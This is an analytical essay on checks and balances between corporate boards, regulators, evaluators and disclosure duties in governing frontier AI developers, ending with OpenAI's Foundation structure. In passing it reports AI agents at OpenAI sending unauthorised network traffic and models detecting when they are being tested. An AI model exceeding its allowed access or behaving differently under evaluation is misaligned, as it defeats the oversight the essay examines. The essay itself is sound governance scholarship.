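# Checks and balances between corporate and national governance of frontier AI development

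## The bodies that oversee a frontier developer and what counts as a check

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Only a few companies do this, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Laws that target them identify them by the computing power they use and the revenue they earn. Their decisions about what to train, how carefully to test it and when to release it affect people who have no contract with them, many in other countries.

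Corporate governance and national governance both affect those decisions. Corporate governance is the set of rules and bodies through which a company's owners and directors control its managers. National governance is the set of laws, agencies and courts through which a state controls companies under its jurisdiction. Each can partly make up for the other's weaknesses, and the phrase "checks and balances", from constitutional theory, describes arrangements meant to ensure that they do. A check is one body's power to find out about, question, stop or penalise another's conduct.

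### The parties

Inside the company, management (the chief executive and senior staff) decides what to train and release. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can overrule or dismiss them. Investors supply the capital and usually elect at least some of the directors. Employees build and test the models, so they often see a problem before anyone with the power to act on it.

Outside the company, a legislature writes the laws and funds the agencies that apply them. Regulators demand documents, investigate and bring cases. Courts settle disputes, including those over whether a regulator has exceeded its powers. External evaluators are organisations that test a company's models or review its safety claims, and they generally depend on the company for access. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the chief executives of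 Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Evaluators with this kind of access are called embedded evaluators. Scholars, journalists and campaign groups have no formal power, but they analyse information that becomes public and press the bodies that do have power.

These parties do not yet form a system. Companies build the models and make decisions about them, evaluators examine them and give warnings, investors mostly reward speed, and governments regulate within their own borders. Rosenbacke and colleagues find no structure connecting the ability to build frontier AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses how ready countries are to govern the technology, likewise rates evaluation, verification and accountability among the weaker areas.

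### Why neither side governs alone

Competition puts a cautious company at a disadvantage. A developer that spends three more months on tests bears the expense alone, while a rival that skips them reaches customers first. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that competition weakens developers' voluntary safety commitments, and that no institution can compel a company to modify, delay or withdraw a product under them. Leaders of the largest developers largely conceded the point in September 2026, when they said in public that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Existing spending commitments add to the pressure. The news outlet The Information estimated that Anthropic entered agreements for computing capacity worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run years ahead.

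Governments have different weaknesses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says most states struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to adapt as quickly as the models change. A national law also covers only one country, even though the systems operate in many.

Government oversight can also have political motives. The opinion article *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes a few weeks in autumn 2026 in which President Trump threatened developers with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down, then brought them together to sign a voluntary safety accord. The next morning, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, revealed an investigation into several of the signatories. Days later, Trump put the chairman on a task force managing relations with those companies. The sequence shows how hard it can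 be for an outsider to tell enforcement from pressure, though it does not prove that anyone misused the investigation.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn of corporate racing if the government regulates lightly and of an authoritarian power grab if the government runs the project itself. They favour an international halt, so they have little reason to understate the risks of either arrangement. *Frontier AI Auditing* more modestly recommends that private auditors do most of the inspecting under public standards, partly to avoid concentrating oversight power in one institution.

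### Five conditions of a working check

Formal power may achieve very little. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate technical control (whether anyone can monitor and stop an AI system) from institutional control (whether identifiable people are in a position to decide that someone should do so). Their account of institutional control yields five conditions, which apply equally to boards, regulators and evaluators.

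- Information: the body learns of the conduct in enough detail to judge it.
- Authority: a law, a contract or the company's own charter entitles the body to act on what it learns.
- Independence: the people the body oversees do not control its appointments, its pay or its survival.
- Time: the body can act while action still changes the outcome.
- Consequences: something follows for the developer when the body finds fault, and for the body when it fails to act.

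Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had an auditor, Arthur Andersen, that met several of these conditions. Andersen could read the accounts and refuse to sign them, but these powers did not make up for its lack of independence. Enron paid Andersen millions, Andersen signed the books, and both firms went under.

Lack of time can be as damaging. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents. Even with full internal access, they did not understand its wider significance until after an audit in July. An outside body would probably have taken longer.

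### The theory behind the conditions

Independence has the longest history of the five. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US constitution, James Madison assumed that good intentions would not restrain power. He argued that each department of government should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others and should not depend on them for pay. They also needed legal means and personal motives to resist encroachment: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Madison saw the same method at work in private affairs, which gives some support for applying it to companies.

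He allowed an exception for judges. They need unusual qualifications, so whoever appoints them should choose for skill, and permanent tenure then makes them independent of the appointer. AI evaluators present the same difficulty, because many of the people able to do the work have come from a developer or will go to one. Job security may protect their judgement better than a rule about where they worked before.

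Principal-agent theory studies what happens when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, who knows more about the work and wants something different. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) applied it to companies whose owners do not run them, and called the resulting costs "agency costs". Frontier AI involves several such relationships, since the public relies on governments, governments rely on developers, and boards rely on executives. In each, the better-informed party may also have the stronger incentive to proceed. A supervisor narrows the information gap but is itself another agent, which relies on the company for access and is hard for outsiders to judge.

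In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body that receives the account. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The mere possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The sanction need not come from the forum. In many countries an ombudsman can expose bad administration but cannot punish it, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. A body that lacks one of the five conditions can therefore still be useful if another body reliably supplies it.

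Bovens wrote about public institutions, but two problems he describes also apply to companies. The first, "many eyes", is that an organisation answers to several forums that each judge it by different criteria. The second, "many hands", is that so many people contribute to a decision that no outsider can tell who made it. A forum can respond by holding the whole organisation liable, blaming the person at the top, treating every member as responsible, or judging each person on their own contribution. He considers the last approach the most morally defensible, though it requires records of who did what.

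Accountability in this sense mostly applies after a decision has been made. For decisions that cannot be undone, a designer also needs stop authority, the recognised power to halt a training run, a release or a running system rather than just advise halting it.

### A third party against capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) observed in *Tripartism* that the same conditions foster both good regulation and capture. When the same inspectors and companies meet repeatedly, they learn to trust each other, and the regulator can overlook a technical breach in return for a real effort to reduce harm. That familiarity can also lead the regulator to adopt the company's point of view. The usual remedies are to narrow the regulator's discretion, rotate its staff or give one agency many industries to oversee. These all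 work by keeping the regulator and the company at a distance, so they tend to reduce cooperation too. Frontier AI is a hard case because it is a single industry with few companies and a small pool of experts.

The model treats capture as a matter of degree. A regulator gives weight α to the company's interests and 1 − α to the public's. In an invented example, a company that evades the rules gains 5 and the public gains 0 if the regulator is lenient, while strict enforcement gives each of them 1. Leniency is then worth 5α to the regulator, and enforcement is worth α + (1 − α) = 1. An uncaptured regulator, with α at zero, enforces the rules. Once α passes 0.2, the regulator prefers leniency and the threat of enforcement disappears. On these numbers, a regulator can stop enforcing the rules without anyone taking a bribe, even while it gives nearly four-fifths of the weight to the public's interests.

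Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group, such as a trade union or an environmental organisation, as a third player. The group would see what the regulator sees, sit in on its negotiations and could bring a case when the regulator would not. Rival groups ready to take its place would keep it honest. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the approach, Braithwaite says that without a third party the power of money will capture and corrupt regulation.

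The two authors called their case "purely theoretical". *Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that they underrate the subtle influence of interest groups, and questions whether their proposals would make regulation serve the general welfare any better. The objection seems stronger against giving a group the power to prosecute than against giving it access to information, since a group with a private agenda can do more damage with a lawsuit than with a document. Access still carries some risk in AI, where a safety file may describe a weakness that an attacker could use.

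### Where the constitutional analogy breaks down

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) extends constitutional balancing to states, enterprises, the people and AI systems themselves. The comparison helps identify missing powers, such as an oversight body's power to compel testimony, but it is misleading about the standing of the parties.

The departments of government that Madison described drew their authority from the same people and worked under the same constitution. A board draws its authority from the company's owners and from company law, which a legislature can rewrite, so the state has legal authority over the company. But governments also depend on developers to some extent, because they use the developers' systems, tax their profits and in some cases invest in them. Unlike a court, which cannot leave the constitution that created it, a company can also restructure or move work to another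 jurisdiction.

The larger difference is that people affected by an AI model have no vote on its developer. Madison considered dependence on the people "the primary controul on the government" and rivalry between departments an extra precaution. Without that vote, rivalry between the bodies that oversee a developer has to serve as the main safeguard.

Madison also expected the departments of government to be unequal. He thought the legislature would dominate, so he proposed dividing it. The same reasoning favours dividing the state's power over AI among agencies, courts and levels of government, but it gives no reason to build up companies as the state's equals. *The Digital Gorilla* warns, however, that spreading power too widely can start a race to the bottom.

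### A test for claims of control

Almost any organisation can claim to have oversight. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers, investors and governments to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can block a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside the organisation checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

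An acceptable answer has four parts. The first is the name of the person who owns the decision, rather than a committee or job title. That person must have defined authority, and others must be able to question them afterwards. The second is the date the arrangement took effect or will do so. The third is a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions were challenged and how many changed as a result. The fourth is a description of a stop that someone has used or has tested while independent observers watched, or an honest statement that neither has happened.

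The statement "Our board has full oversight of safety" meets none of the criteria for a check. A developer could meet them by naming the person who has had the power since 1 March to halt any training run, reporting that staff challenged forty decisions and changed six, and describing a shutdown rehearsal that outsiders observed in June.

The requirement that a stop has been used or tested reflects experience elsewhere. Switzerland's financial regulator used many of its broad powers over Credit Suisse, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Many stops do not prove that oversight is good, though, because they may result from careless work earlier in the process. The number of decisions that changed after a challenge is a better measure.

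A decision owner who reports to the chief executive, and whose bonus depends on the launch, could satisfy all four parts of the test. Rosenbacke and colleagues address independence separately by asking who can fire the overseer and who pays the pension, and anyone who uses the test should ask that too. They concede that no theory they cite establishes that their measures will work, and three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. Even so, the test is easy to apply and hard to satisfy with general assurances. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no developer that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

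The table below gives each body's usual powers and the conditions it most often lacks. Particular laws, contracts and charters change the details.

| Body | Acts on | What it can do | What it most often lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Employees, models | Start, delay or halt training and release | Independence from commercial pressure |
| Board | Management | Question, overrule or dismiss executives | Information of its own, time |
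| Investors | Board, management | Elect directors, withhold money, sue | Technical information, a motive to slow down |
| Employees | Management, board | Notice problems, object, report them | Authority, protection from retaliation |
| Regulators | Developers | Demand information, investigate, seek penalties, order a halt where the law allows | Expertise, reach across borders |
| Legislatures | Developers, regulators | Write duties into law, hold hearings, control budgets | Time, technical information |
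| Courts | Developers, governments | Order remedies, strike down unlawful acts | Time, since they wait for someone to bring a case |
| External evaluators | Developers | Test models, review claims, warn | Authority to stop, sometimes financial independence |
| Scholars, journalists, campaign groups | Developers, governments | Analyse, publicise, press others to act | Inside information, formal authority |

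## Why outsiders need disclosure before they can hold a developer to account

Board members and employees can ask colleagues what a developer is doing, but outsiders mostly depend on what the developer discloses. A regulator cannot fine a developer for conduct it doesn't know about, and an independent evaluator can do little without information to evaluate. Developers may disclose information voluntarily or under a disclosure duty, which is a legal obligation to give specified information to the public, a regulator or both.

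### The argument step by step

To judge a developer's decision, an outsider needs to know what the developer promised, what it did and what happened as a result. Developers often make such promises in a safety framework, a published document that lists which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that scores above 60%. The framework alone does not show whether anyone ran the test, and a score of 70% means little without the limit. An outsider who has the framework, the score and the release date can show that releasing the model broke the promise. To tell whether 60% was a sensible limit, the outsider also needs evidence of what people did with the model after its release.

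The developer holds nearly all of this evidence because it wrote the framework, ran the test, decided on the release and keeps the logs of how customers use the model. Without these records, an outsider cannot check whether the developer's claims are true. A careful developer therefore cannot prove that it is more careful than its rivals, which reduces the commercial reward for care.

Bovens treats openness as a prerequisite for accountability rather than a form of it. Publication gives outsiders information they can use, but does not oblige anyone to read it or ask questions.

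The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the evidence has to come from the developer. Outsiders can sometimes measure harm themselves, an employee may leak a document, and a court can order a company to hand over its files. But outside measurement usually begins after release, leaks depend on somebody taking a personal risk, and lawsuits tend to follow an injury. The argument is therefore strongest for what happens before a release and for models that a developer uses only internally.

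### What scholars need

Scholars hold developers to account largely by checking their claims, for example by repeating a test to see whether they get the same result. To replicate a published score, they need the questions, the scoring rules, the instructions and tools the model received, and the same version of the model. Developers seldom disclose this much detail. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) gives thirteen companies an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency, and only IBM disclosed enough for outsiders to replicate its training data.

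Scholars also need permission to test models. Anyone with an account can use most major models, but Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research. A researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or even legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour, a legal protection for good-faith testing like the one cybersecurity testers have. A safe harbour would not give researchers access to unreleased models, so outsiders would still need disclosure.

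Independent measurement is valuable partly because developers do not fully understand their own models. Thousands of outsiders are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs, and they come from more countries and disciplines. But they need some of the company's data. For example, a scholar who wants to measure how a model affects employment has to know who uses it and for what. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the companies that host models could publish regular reports on how they are used, including models whose original developers cannot track their use.

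### What the public needs

Few members of the public will ever test a model. They use disclosed information, often with help from journalists and campaign groups, to decide how to vote, what to buy, whether to sue and what to campaign for.

Voters need disclosure to judge their government as well as the developers. If a government claims its light rules are working, voters cannot assess that claim when only the companies know how they behave. Campaigners need something specific, such as a missed deadline or an abandoned test, because a legislator can easily deflect a general complaint about secrecy. People who sue usually have to show what the company did and, for some claims, what it knew, and most of that evidence is in internal records.

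Buyers are in a weaker position than in most markets. A model may run inside another company's application without the user's knowledge. Refusing to buy also gives little protection, since a person who never uses a model can still be harmed by an attack it helped someone else carry out. Disclosure about frontier AI therefore has to work mainly through politics, courts and regulators.

### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

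Bommasani and colleagues use the history of other industries to show the harm secrecy can cause, but they stress that they do not attribute those industries' motives to AI developers.

By the 1950s, independent researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they emphasised uncertainty and funded organisations that called for further study. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". In 1966 the US government required cigarette packets to carry a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for this line over stronger warnings, and opposed a bill in South Dakota that would have added a skull and crossbones. Lawsuits eventually exposed the companies' internal documents.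 In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

The oil industry followed a similar course. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company called such projections speculative. An engineer warned the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the institute published an optimistic booklet on expanding the use of fossil fuels.

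In both industries, outsiders discovered the danger without the companies' help, but they lacked proof of what the companies knew. That proof mattered because the companies' main defence was doubt, and a company can hardly call a finding uncertain once the public has read that its own scientists agree with it. An AI developer could likewise publicly doubt a risk that its own tests had confirmed, but in that case outsiders might have no independent research with which to challenge it.

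These cases show the harm that concealment can do, but not that a disclosure law would have prevented it. The history of the internet gives reason to doubt that it would have. Researchers wrote openly about the internet's security weaknesses, and one 1976 article documented 339 computer crimes from a single year. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Although policymakers had this information, they continued to respond to individual incidents rather than require structural reforms.

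### Whether mandatory disclosure changes conduct

Governments have required disclosure in many other fields, which provides some evidence of what it achieves. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) examined fifteen American schemes that make organisations publish comparable facts for a public purpose, an approach often called targeted transparency. When a scheme succeeds, people learn something new and change what they buy or how they vote, and the organisations notice and improve in order to compete. This cycle usually starts only if the information reaches people when they are making a decision, in a form they can use. Some of the fifteen schemes were highly effective, some moderately so and some not at all. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) extended the analysis to eighteen policies, some outside the United States, and called such schemes "frequently ineffective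 or counterproductive".

Some of the best evidence for disclosure comes from drinking water. From 1998, US law required water suppliers to report any breaches of safety standards to their customers each year. The smallest suppliers only had to provide the report on request, while larger ones had to publish it, post it to customers or put it online. In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) matched similar suppliers that faced different requirements and compared their records before and after the rule. Disclosure cut breaches of health standards by about 33%, and the effect lasted for at least four years.

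Customer pressure probably does not explain the result. Nearly all the suppliers were local monopolies, and the effect did not vary with their customers' income or politics. Baker and colleagues think it more likely that suppliers learned from having to measure and report their performance, although they could not test this directly. They also could not rule out that some suppliers timed their samples to avoid finding a breach. If the learning explanation is right, a disclosure duty could improve a developer's conduct even if few people read the reports. The gain would be smaller at a developer that already runs the tests. Water suppliers also reported against legal limits for each contaminant, but dangerous AI capabilities have no equally settled measures.

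Restaurant hygiene grades are the most famous success, and the evidence for them is weaker than their reputation. In 1998 Los Angeles County began to require restaurants to display a grade of A, B or C in the window. In a study published in 2003, Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose, that customers responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. The last figure rests on a double comparison:

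effect of grades = (change in foodborne cases in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California) − (the same difference for other digestive illnesses)

The first bracket removes statewide trends, and the second removes anything that affected all digestive illness in Los Angeles.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and that cases were already falling when it did. The original method showed almost the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading policies. The original statistical model had also left out part of the double comparison, and the effect disappeared when they restored it. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, stood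 by their conclusion. They accepted that the fall was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the benefits of grading may have spilled over into nearby counties. This explanation seems unlikely, because the spillover would have to have been about as large as the effect in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, so the grades may well have changed restaurants' conduct without a measurable effect on health. By then nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted grading, and the illness figure had come up in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

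The Toxics Release Inventory, which has required American companies to report releases of listed chemicals since the late 1980s, has a similar history. Reported releases fell by 44%, and many scholars concluded that disclosure alone could reduce pollution. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article, reports that later studies attributed most of the fall to "paper changes", such as passing waste to another company, and that early studies put actual releases at up to 2.5 times the reported amounts. It concludes that disclosure works best when tied to legal consequences. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, likewise finds that if the inventory did lead companies to clean up, the most likely reason is that state and local governments used the data.

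Disclosure can change a developer's conduct, but a drop in the number of dangerous capabilities it reports is poor evidence of such a change. The developer may have built a safer model or chosen an easier test.

### Objections to relying on disclosure

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* that people too easily equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. An algorithm's effects depend on the people and institutions around it, so looking inside it may explain little. The objection is especially strong for AI models, because nobody can read a model's behaviour from its billions of numerical parameters. Bommasani and colleagues also cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so even honestly reported test results may understate the danger.

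However, most of what outsiders need to know concerns the company's conduct rather than the model's internals. They need no technical knowledge to see that a company promised a test in March and released the model in February without one. The objection is a good reason to ask for records of decisions as well as facts about models. This fits Ananny and Crawford's advice to look across a whole system of people and technology rather than only inside it. The objection is still strong against anyone who treats a published test result as proof of safety.

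Critics also argue that people often cannot act on the information they receive. Shoppers who wanted to lose weight used nutrition labels to cut calories and often ignored the saturated fats the policy was meant to reduce. In *Transparency ≠ Accountability* (2016), danah boyd, the founder of the research institute Data & Society, went further and argued that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope" and hides the real politics.

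The Toxics Release Inventory listed pollution by the weight of each chemical, which is a poor guide to the danger to health. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2009), in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that when state governments simply passed on the raw figures, companies released fewer pounds of chemicals but the risk to health barely changed. The risk fell significantly in states that turned the figures into analysis people could understand. A disclosure scheme for AI should therefore include money for somebody to interpret the results. This is only a partial remedy, and it does not answer boyd's political point, since a clear report can still go to people with no power to use it.

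Companies may also disclose selectively. When Maricopa County in Arizona made restaurant grades voluntary, only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, *Incomplete Disclosure*, 2016). Mandatory disclosure stops companies from simply staying silent, but they can still evade it. After US power plants had to disclose their carbon emissions, those owned by companies in the S&P 500 share index cut their emission rates by 14%. But some companies moved production to plants that the rule did not cover (Niskanen Center, *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants*, 2024). A developer could similarly move risky work to a model that falls below a law's threshold. Critics call publication without real change "transparency washing". Bommasani and colleagues reply that clear standards, outside verification and a plan for using the information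 make it less likely; disclosure does not automatically bring any of these.

The most common objection from companies is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Bommasani and colleagues think the conflict is smaller than it looks, because the industry still discloses so little that it could reveal more without much loss. Competitors already know some of what the public does not, and a government with good security can receive the rest in confidence. Developers can describe a general type of risk openly and hold back the details of a weakness until others have had time to fix it. This practice comes from computer security, and it works better for flaws that somebody can repair than for dangerous capabilities. A developer that has published a model's parameters cannot recall the downloaded copies, so instructions for drawing out a dangerous ability would stay useful to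 an attacker.

In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that experts who must justify every decision to the public may start to act only on reasons the public can follow, and lose much of the value of their expertise. For example, a safety team might drop a worrying but hard-to-explain result in favour of a simple score. This is a reason to let developers explain some of their decisions to other experts rather than to the public.

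### Three audiences for disclosure

Several of these objections are weaker if different audiences receive different information. Bommasani and colleagues would often prioritize the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are frequently the first to notice harm and governments have limited resources. But rivals and attackers can also read anything disclosed to the public.

A regulator can receive confidential information and, where the law allows, demand more and impose penalties. But it may lack the staff to understand the information or be too close to the industry to act on it, and outsiders cannot easily tell if it does nothing.

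Vetted researchers can study confidential material under agreed conditions and publish their conclusions without revealing secrets. The US Census Bureau has long run secure centres where researchers do this. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, found that as the centres spread to new places, researchers made more use of confidential data and published more policy-relevant articles in leading journals. Unlike the Census Bureau, a developer has a product to protect and can favour friendly researchers if it chooses them itself, so somebody else should do the vetting.

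A test result from 2025 shows how the division could work. Google reported that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. That threshold is set below a more serious level, at which a model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Google thought later versions might reach that level within months. The table proposes what each audience would need to hold the company to account for such a result. It does not record what Google supplied.

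| Audience | What it would receive | What it could do | What it would not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Both thresholds, the fact and date of the alert, the company's planned response | Compare the response with the safety framework, press legislators, ask why a deadline passed | Test tasks, methods for drawing out the capability |
| Regulator | Full scores and their uncertainty, security measures, the record of who approved the release and why | Question those people, order further tests or seek penalties where the law allows | Nothing relevant to the decision |
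| Vetted researcher | Test tasks, scoring rules, access to the same version of the model | Repeat the test, publish a view on whether the threshold is meaningful | Customer data, commercial plans |

All three should receive information from the same record, so that the researcher or the regulator can object if the public summary is misleading. Even the short public version can help outsiders hold a developer to account. When Google was late in publishing the technical documents for Gemini 2.5, British lawmakers took the matter up without needing to see any test questions, because the company had publicly committed to releasing the documents.

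### Necessary but not sufficient

In practice, outsiders need disclosure to hold a frontier developer to account for its internal conduct, because they cannot otherwise observe a skipped test or an ignored warning. The alternatives can take a long time, as the tobacco lawsuits show. Disclosure does not always have to be public, because a regulator can act on a confidential file. Some harms also come to light without the company revealing them.

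Disclosure helps hold a developer to account only if someone with power over the developer has an occasion to act on the information. American mortgage lending is a model. A 1975 law, which Congress later strengthened, made banks publish their lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. After early figures suggested discrimination, Congress allowed regulators to consider the data when deciding whether to approve a bank's merger, as Fung, Graham and colleagues recount. A bank could then lose a merger because of a poor lending record. A law that requires developers to publish their test results similarly needs to be tied to a decision that the results can influence, such as whether a model may go on sale or whether a government agency may buy it.

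## Testing whether a board can stop its own company

A board of directors can act on a worrying test result before any regulator or court hears of it. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, so in principle their directors can delay any release. That power is weak if management controls what the directors learn, or if someone can replace them for using it. An outside assessor can check much of this using the company's charter, stock exchange filings, safety framework and record of past decisions.

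### The procedure

| Question | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the directors? | Charter, share classes, trust agreements | The chief executive controls most of the seats |
| Who decides on a release? | Safety framework, committee charters | No document names the person, or the board hears afterwards |
| What do directors learn, and when? | Reporting rules, the committee's staff and budget | Everything reaches them through management |
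| Who can change these rules? | Amendment clauses, agreements with regulators | The people under restraint can lift it themselves |
| Has anyone used the stop? | Sworn testimony, public reports, rehearsals | Never, or only when management already agreed |

For each power, the assessor should count the fewest people who can use it and the fewest who can block its use. These counts often differ from the impression a diagram of the structure gives, because the same people may sit on two bodies or a seat may be empty.

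The default also matters. A tied board lets a release go ahead if management may release a model unless the board objects, but blocks it if the release needs the board's approval.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests above their own. Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A plaintiff will usually lose unless they can rebut that presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a personal stake in the decision.

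The business judgment rule protects a board that delays a profitable model over a safety concern, but it also protects one that reads the safety report and releases the model anyway. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) notes that the rule leaves safety-minded managers significant leeway, but that other legal and social norms push them towards profit.

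Directors can also be liable for failing to pay attention. The Delaware Court of Chancery described this duty of oversight in the 1996 *Caremark* case, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed it in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. Such claims rarely succeed, but courts have let some proceed. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream that caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. According to the complaint, its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2019. In 2021, the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 Max killed 346 people. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle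 it.

A frontier developer's board that had no regular way to hear about dangerous capabilities would resemble Blue Bell's. But shareholders bring oversight claims on the company's behalf, usually after the harm, and any money goes to the company rather than the victims. Courts also apply the duty of oversight more readily to breaches of law than to risky business decisions. A statute requiring a developer to follow its own safety framework would therefore strengthen that duty too, since directors who ignored a breach of the framework would be ignoring illegal conduct.

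OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. Those affected cannot sue to enforce this duty. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

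The listing exception cut the shareholding needed to sue at Anthropic by a factor of roughly 15,000, from $30 billion to $2 million. Before the company went public in November 2026, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put its expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, 2% of which is $30 billion. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, at which $2 million buys about 22,500 shares. A pension fund or a group of concerned investors could now hold enough shares to sue.

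A lawsuit over the balancing duty would still probably fail, because the statute treats directors as having met that duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a company can use the public purpose as a pretext and that the legal form will do little to stop it. Anthropic largely agrees, explaining in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but makes them directly accountable only to stockholders. Both companies therefore added a second body with power over the board.

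### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its board later controlled a commercial subsidiary. In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the plan. OpenAI changed the plan under pressure from them, and in October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new public benefit corporation.

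The Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake KPBS (2025) valued at $130 billion. Other shareholders can normally outvote a 26% holder, but the Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds that stock. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole", so someone else may have it too. The Foundation's own board decides whether to give up the Class N stock.

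The two attorneys general obtained similar conditions. The main ones, from the memorandum and from the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), are these:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
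- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation rather than the company. It can require safety measures, up to and including a halt to a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive.
- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must stay off the company's board.
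- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new stock that votes on directors.
- The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its right to appoint directors.

The duty to consider only the mission is much stricter than the ordinary balancing duty. A director who wants to stop a release does not have to show that the danger outweighs the lost revenue, because the revenue is legally irrelevant. The scope of this duty depends on which decisions count as "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not published its interpretation.

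On paper, the committee can stop a release, but it does not make the initial decision. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how, under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards before the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can then intervene. Under the memorandum, the committee is also to have "an effective approval right" through a contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI had to give that contract to the attorney general but has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a release waits for the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects.

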